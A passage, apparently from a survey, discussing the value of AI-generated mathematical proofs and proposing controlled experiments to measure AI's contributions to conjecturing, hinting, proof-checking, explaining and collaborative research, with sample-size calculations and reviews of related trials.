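1. A proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs.
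2. A correct proof can fail to serve those purposes.
3. An incorrect proof can serve them.
4. So producing correct proofs is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics.

They support the second premise with a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, in which an oracle can tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would end mathematics, because new methods and concepts come from the search for proofs. For the third premise, they point to failed proofs that were exceptionally valuable. The draft that Lackenby repaired is a modest recent example.

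A stronger conclusion is that an AI proof has mathematical value only if it leads people to engage with it. That requires a further premise, that a proof can serve mathematicians' purposes only when people work with it. The Landau–Siegel proof fits this premise well. The 7/8 theorem had already excluded the zeros, so the nine-page proof was valuable mainly for its method, and that value depended on people taking up the method.

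The 7/8 theorem is a harder case. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences already follow from it. Those consequences hold if the proof is correct, even if nobody finds it illuminating. People can also learn from a correct answer when to stop a line of work. Granville said "It's all moot now" about number theorists' work on what would follow if Landau–Siegel zeros existed.

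If applying a theorem counts as engaging with it, as a defender could reply, then nearly every useful result qualifies, and the claim amounts to little more than that a proof nobody uses has no use. If engagement means understanding the proof, the claim is more interesting, but the 7/8 theorem counts against it. The narrower conclusion, the fourth step above, holds if "in itself" means that a correct proof can still be worthless, but not if establishing an important fact is already a contribution.

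The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, take a position between these. They accept that a Lean proof secures certainty, which they call a genuine and important contribution. But they distinguish an answer from a solution, which also needs a proof that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use. On their view, an answer can have value before anyone understands why it is true, and the distinction explains why Banks and the others still had something to add.

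### The medallists' declaration and its critics

The 25 Fields medallists published their declaration on 11 September, less than four weeks before OpenAI released the Landau–Siegel proof. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard problem solving as only a proxy for understanding, so they think companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. According to Weinreich, about 8,000 people had endorsed the declaration by late September.

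Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, agrees about the proxy. To replace it, Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that new and compelling "motivated explanations" get the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. That would reward work like Granville's. Sophie Huiberts thinks whoever proves the theorem should explain it. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) says that an author must at least make clear which steps are new and which well known, and criticizes OpenAI for leaving out attributions. Volunteers have begun to do some of this work for OpenAI through a site that Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced in *oai-math-revised*.

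Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, welcomes the results, though he shares some of these complaints. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls OpenAI's papers "atrociously written" but finds "some tremendous ideas" in them. He rejects the fear that AI is hollowing out the subject. He thinks that even if AI had solved every problem in the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, it would be naive to say it had solved number theory, just as the periodic table did not solve chemistry.

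So Calegari, unlike Gowers, shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for. He differs from them in emphasis, seeing the new proofs mainly as more mathematics to understand. The Landau–Siegel proof supports him, but it was an easy case because it was short, it used familiar tools, and many experts already cared about the question. Three days after the far longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, Calegari wrote on his blog, Persiflage (*Initial Thoughts on RH*, 2026), that he looked forward to learning more about it "as we collectively come to understand it".

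## How tests of each role could be designed

Even if Granville's students master the Landau–Siegel argument, nobody will know whether they would have learned it equally well from an AI system's explanation, because there is no second class to compare them with. *Mathematics in the age of AI* notes that most evidence about what AI can do in mathematics was not gathered under controlled conditions. The main exception, First Proof, tests finished proofs.

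The table gives one design for each role. "New" marks a design that is suggested here and has no known published example.

| Role | Outcome to measure | Comparison | Who judges | Main way it could mislead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing questions | Which conjecture experts would rather pursue, and later whether anyone does | AI and human conjectures on the same topic | Specialists who don't know the source | The style gives away the source | Published, but with AI on both sides |
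| Proposing proof ideas | Progress towards a proof after a hint | Hints from an AI system, a person and an irrelevant source | Referees who don't know which hint each person had | The hint contains the whole proof | New |
| Checking | Errors found and false alarms | A referee, an AI system, and both together | Experts who have already located the errors | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones | Published for competition mathematics |
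| Explaining | What readers can do unaided a week later | AI and human explanations of the same proof | Graders who don't know which one each reader had | Some readers already knew the subject | New |

### Comparing conjectures blind

The closest published design is the pairwise comparison by Kambhamettu and colleagues, which started from recent research papers. Both conjectures in each pair came from AI agents, and one mathematician judged 12 of the pairs. A test of AI against people could start the same way, with an AI system and a mathematician in the field each submitting one new conjecture for each paper.

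Both would use a common format. Kambhamettu and colleagues required a bulleted list of definitions and assumptions followed by a single assertion, with a limit of 300 words in total. Their agents also wrote up to 1,500 words in support of each conjecture. A comparison with people should probably leave out that supporting text, since a long argument is more likely to reveal who wrote it. At the end, the organizers can ask the judges to guess each source. If they guess right much more than half the time, the test was not really blind.

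Before any expert sees a pair, other people check each conjecture for three faults:

- **Falsity:** they search for counterexamples and try to prove the opposite.
- **Prior publication:** they search for the statement, including versions in other terminology.
- **Triviality:** a specialist spends an hour trying to derive it from known results. A proof by an AI system would not be enough to show triviality, since these systems now prove hard theorems.

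The organizers drop any pair with a faulty conjecture from the comparison, but they still have to publish the number of faults. Suppose 40 of 100 AI conjectures fail the checks and 10 of 100 human ones do. Experts might like the remaining conjectures equally well, and reporting only that result would hide the AI system's higher failure rate.

The judges then choose which conjecture in each pair they would rather spend a month on, or call it a tie. A language model could do this more cheaply, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models focus on technical validity and give too little attention to novelty. The model's choices would therefore need to be checked against those of experts first.

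### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose experts really do prefer one source with probability p. The number of untied comparisons that gives an 80% chance of detecting this, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is roughly

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If experts prefer one source two times in three, the square root is 0.471 and the top of the fraction is about 1.376. Dividing by 1/6 gives 8.26, and squaring gives 68, so about 70 comparisons are enough. With 70 comparisons, a source passes if experts choose it at least 44 times. A source that they prefer two times in three would be chosen about 47 times on average and would pass roughly 79% of such tests.

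Detecting a weaker preference of 60% would take about 195 comparisons. In the study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, about one in eight overall judgements was a tie, and at that rate it would take 80 pairs to get 70 untied comparisons. Their single expert judged 12 pairs, which gave only an 18% chance of detecting a two-in-three preference, so the lack of a clear result is little evidence for or against a preference.

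The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If three experts judge each pair and their choices have a correlation of 0.5, each judgement carries only half as much information as an independent one. The test would then need 140 judgements, or about 47 pairs. The test also needs several experts, because if one person judged all 70 pairs, the results would show only that person's taste.

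### Whether anyone takes the conjectures up

Experts' opinion of an idea can change once somebody has worked on it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers in language technology to carry out an idea from either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. On a ten-point scale, the average overall score fell from 5.4 before the work to 3.4 after it for the AI ideas, and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas.

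The AI ideas therefore lost their early lead, but it is less clear that they ended up worse. The difference in favour of the human ideas is significant if all 181 reviews are treated as independent (p = 0.01), but not if each idea's scores are averaged first (p = 0.18). The model is also old, and the study tested language-technology projects rather than conjectures. The design would still carry over to mathematics, with researchers spending a month on a conjecture before experts judge it again.

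Later use by other people is a third kind of evidence. *IdeaReward* (2026), which trains models to score research ideas, distinguishes this from expert judgement of a new idea and from peer review of the finished paper. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, tried to measure later use automatically in AI research. A language model wrote 200 ideas, half with access to papers from before June 2023 and half from a topic name alone. A program then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for similar work and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. Ideas with no match scored 0.

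Ideas written with access to papers averaged 0.297 and those written without it averaged 0.119, whereas an LLM judge rated the two groups almost the same. But the ratio between the groups ranged from 1.1 to 3.8 depending on how close a match had to be, and Jiang chose a threshold partly because it separated them well. The model's training data ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the "future" papers. One of the showcase matches, an image-generation method called IP-Adapter, appeared in August 2023.

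A faster estimate uses the citations of papers on neighbouring topics. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI ideas scored 21% lower on this measure, on average, than human papers that followed up the same work. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields without a significant difference. That is weak evidence of equality, because the estimate correlates only weakly (0.155) with the citations human papers actually received.

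Organizers could follow every conjecture in the test for about three years and count the papers in which people with no connection to the test prove it, refute it or build on it. Counting resolved conjectures would not be enough, because an AI system might settle one overnight without anyone caring about the answer. Papers in which people use the answer or ask a further question are more informative.

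Publicity could distort this count. If a company announces that its model has made a remarkable conjecture, many more people will read it, and some will work on it because any result will attract attention. Knuth's fame probably brought readers to the grid problem that Claude helped to solve. Some mathematicians may also avoid a conjecture because it is labelled as a machine's.

The organizers could reduce both effects by publishing all the conjectures in one plain list, in random order, with the sources encrypted until the count is complete. They would also have to keep the judges' favourites secret. Another option is to promote some randomly chosen conjectures in talks and measure how much difference the promotion makes. However, if the sources are secret, the human entries might be second-rate, because few mathematicians would give up credit for their best conjecture for three years.

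### Testing a proof idea as a hint

According to Gowers, a suitable expert given the right small hint could often have found an AI system's solution. An experiment could test whether AI systems can supply such hints.

Specialists would each spend two hours on a problem with an unpublished solution, then receive a hint of at most 50 words and work for another two hours. One third of the hints would come from an AI system and one third from a mathematician, both without access to the solution. The rest would be sensible remarks written for a different problem in the same field.

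Suppose the task is to prove that d(n) = (n+1)³ − n³ always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 6. A useful hint is that one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. An irrelevant hint is that every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. The second hint is true, concerns remainders and looks just as promising, but it does not lead to the proof.

The irrelevant hints are needed because any hint may encourage people or prompt them to start over. But irrelevant hints may also waste people's time, which would make the other hints look better than they are. A fourth group without hints would show whether this happened.

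To measure progress, the problem's contributor would list the main steps of the known proof in advance, much as Abouzaid and colleagues had contributors register what was new in their proofs. Referees would then score each person's notes without knowing which hint the person had received. They would also need to credit progress towards a proof by other routes. ProofCouncil's proof about the random string used a method the contributor had thought unsuitable, so a fixed list of steps would have missed it.

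If 30% of people make real progress after an irrelevant hint and 60% after an AI hint, the experiment needs about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should leave out problems that a counterexample would settle, because a 50-word hint can be long enough to state the whole answer.

The nearest published experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), concerns AI research. It is designed to measure how well people and models choose experiments, apart from how well they write code. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then runs it and reports back, without being told whether a human or a model proposed it. Two monitoring models read the messages in each direction to make sure both sides keep to their roles.

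Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched those attempts with 2.3 times less computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike a half-formed proof, these tasks give quick numerical feedback.

Mathematicians could still borrow the idea of a fixed partner. Instead of recruiting 126 specialists, they could give the hints to a weaker language model and see how often it completes the proof. They could repeat each attempt hundreds of times without fatigue or memory of earlier hints affecting the results. The results would show which hints help that model, but a person might need a different kind.

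The number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a test in which the system works without a partner. *From Solvers to Research* describes the task as deciding the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, with the theorem prover given no outside data or theory. The test would measure whether a system can find ideas, not whether its ideas help anyone else. Sarnak's article does not report running it.

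### Errors and explanations

A test of how well AI systems check proofs needs proofs in which experts have already located the errors. Zheng and colleagues mention one such benchmark, Hard2Verify, but it covers only competition mathematics. Organizers could plant errors in correct proofs, but a changed sign is easier to spot than a plausible use of a theorem that does not apply. First Proof's rejected solutions contain misapplied theorems of this kind, and the referees' reports explain the errors. Models may have trained on the published reports, so a fair test would have to use each new batch before its reports appear.

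False alarms matter as much as missed errors. Suppose a checker flags 90% of flawed proofs and 10% of correct ones. If 10 proofs out of 100 are flawed, it will flag 9 of them and 9 of the 90 correct ones. A mathematician who follows up on the flags would waste half of that work on correct proofs, even though the checker classified 90 of the 100 proofs correctly.

A test of explanations could build on *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026), which compared public AI accounts of 11 problems with the human literature on them. The AI accounts concentrated on closing problems and recombining results, while the human papers gave more space to procedures, limits and further research opportunities. Researchers would need to test readers to find out whether this difference affects what people learn.

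Such a test could give graduate students an explanation of a proof written by either an AI system or a mathematician, with the same length limit for both. A week later, the students would try to adapt the argument without help. After reading the proof about cubes, for example, they might have to show that the difference between consecutive fifth powers always leaves remainder 1 when divided by 10. The difference is 5n(n+1)(n² + n + 1) + 1, so the same fact about n(n+1) completes the proof. A short test beforehand would identify students who already knew the method.

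### A crossover trial of working with AI

Tests of single roles can miss what happens when people combine them. A randomized crossover trial would have each mathematician work both with and without AI, so that differences in ability between people largely cancel out. With two problems, A and B, and a week for each, chance would assign every participant to one of four groups:

| Group | First week | Second week |
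|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with AI | B without AI |
| 2 | A without AI | B with AI |
| 3 | B with AI | A without AI |
| 4 | B without AI | A with AI |

Specialists would try to match the problems for difficulty, but First Proof showed that the time people need for a problem is a poor guide to how well AI systems will do on it. The four groups compensate for imperfect matching because each problem is used equally often in each condition. A larger trial would use many such pairs of problems, from several fields.

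Medicine offers a published model for such tests. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a crossover trial in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a GPT-5.4 chat tool and two with any resource they liked. The order varied between physicians. The main analysis grouped results by the condition each physician had been assigned and adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases.

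**Carry-over** is harder to avoid in mathematics. A person who learns a technique from an AI system in the first week can still use that technique in the second week, without AI. Suppose that mathematicians reach 4 of 10 milestones without AI and 6 with it, a true gain of 2. If using AI in the first week helps people reach one extra milestone without it in the second, those who start with AI will reach 6 and then 5, a gain of only 1. Those who start without it will still show a gain of 2, so the trial's average will be 1.5. Comparing only the first weeks gives the correct gain of 2, but it uses half the data and loses the advantage of comparing people with themselves. Choosing the two problems from different areas would also reduce the bias.

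**Skill with the tool** also affects the result. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025), a first-hand account, reports that AI greatly sped up the work but that using it properly required mathematical skills built up over many years. It also suggests that training in using AI tools might help. A trial with beginners would partly measure how quickly they learn the software, so participants should practise beforehand, and the results should show novices and experienced users separately.

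**The AI system also has to work alone** on the same problems, with the same budget. Suppose the person alone reaches 4 milestones, the AI system alone 7, and the two together 6. Comparing the person's results with and without AI would correctly show that AI helps mathematicians, but the system reached more milestones without the person. The partnership adds something only if the joint result is better than both separate results.

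Suitable problems for this comparison are now hard to find. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten First Proof problems in October, so a person would have almost no room to improve on the AI system on similar problems. A trial would need harder or more open-ended tasks, such as finding out as much as possible about a new object in a week. Judges would compare the resulting papers without knowing how each was produced. The organizers could also question the participants afterwards, because a partnership might produce a better paper but leave the mathematician understanding it less.

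### What controlled studies have found

No known controlled study of people using AI covers research mathematics. The closest studies are in software and in the reproduction of published results, where researchers try to obtain a paper's findings again from its data and code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran two trials with software developers (METR, 2026). Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) assigned social scientists to reproduce results alone, with ChatGPT, or by minimally supervising ChatGPT. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five people reproduce results with and without a coding agent running GPT-5.4.

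| Study | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | With AI, tasks took 18% less time for 10 returning developers and 4% less for 47 new ones; both intervals include no effect |
| *AI-Assisted Teams* | 288 researchers in 103 teams | AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams but not better than people alone |
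| Nadgir and colleagues | 5 people, 20 papers, 50 sessions | Sessions without AI took 2.11 times as long |

The first METR trial shows why self-reports are poor evidence. According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to speed them up. Rezchikov's estimate that the AI co-mathematician saved him a week could be wrong in the same way.

A trial in mathematics would probably share a problem with the second METR trial, which lost participants and tasks because developers did not want to work without AI. More developers refused to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI. AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks, so METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger than the trial's estimate. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged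 people from taking part.

METR's possible remedies include shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and assigning tasks instead of letting participants choose them. Both would suit a one-week trial in mathematics, but assigned tasks would not test how participants choose problems. METR also considers assigning each person to use AI on all tasks or none. That would prevent carry-over, but it would need more participants and might drive away even more of the people who dislike working without AI.

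The two reproduction studies seem to disagree, possibly because they used different tools and one measured how often teams succeeded, the other mainly how long people took. Nadgir and colleagues probably underestimate the time saved, because 5 of the 25 sessions without AI stopped at a three-hour limit. But the participants were five of the paper's authors, and the study did not check whether the reproduced results were correct.

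In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after a person had started it, so the speed-up came mostly from handing over the task. The study had no agent-only condition to show whether people improved on what the agent would have done alone. The trial with 103 teams tested people alone, ChatGPT alone, and the two together. It found that people added a lot to ChatGPT's work, but ChatGPT did not raise the success rate of people who could already do the job.

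Studies of published papers cover far more researchers but cannot separate cause from effect. An analysis of 41 million papers, reported in Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026), found that scientists who use AI are more productive, but this may be because productive scientists are quicker to adopt new tools. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counts disclosures of AI use in new mathematics papers, which shows how many people report using it but not whether it helped them.

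Two registered trials may provide better evidence about academic work in general, though neither is specifically about mathematics. *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity* (Huang, Long and Pi, 2025) is designed to measure the quality, efficiency and innovativeness of research writing. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* (Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla, 2026) describes a trial that randomly gives some academics access to an AI research tool.

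### What a test should report

*From Solvers to Research*, a July 2026 survey since updated, notes that existing records of people working with AI on formal mathematics are not a controlled comparison. To make one, it advises researchers to hold the task, interface, budget and person's role constant, then measure whether the proof succeeds, how readable and maintainable it is, how much of the expert's time was used, and what errors were found and corrected.

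The survey also has a checklist for reporting results. Three of its items matter most for the tests described above:

- **Versions:** the exact models, prompts, tools and settings, and the versions of any proof checker and library. "ChatGPT" alone is not enough, since the name has covered many different models.
- **Resources:** computing costs, search budgets and the rule for stopping. A system that ran for two days should not be compared with a person who had an afternoon unless readers can see the difference.
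- **Human intervention:** who chose the problem, supplied references, selected between attempts, corrected mistakes and wrote the final text.

Researchers should also list the attempts that failed or that they left out. Suppose an AI system and a mathematician are equally good at making conjectures, but the system writes 20 and submits the one it judges best, while the mathematician writes one. If the system judges correctly, its entry will beat the mathematician's 20 times in 21. Being able to produce and sort 20 conjectures is a real advantage, but readers need to know how many the system wrote to understand why it won.

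The survey recommends keeping the raw prompts, outputs and abandoned attempts where this is lawful and practical. For a hint experiment, that record would include every hint the AI system drafted, including any that a person rejected. If a mathematician had picked the best of ten drafts, the experiment would have tested the mathematician and the AI system together.
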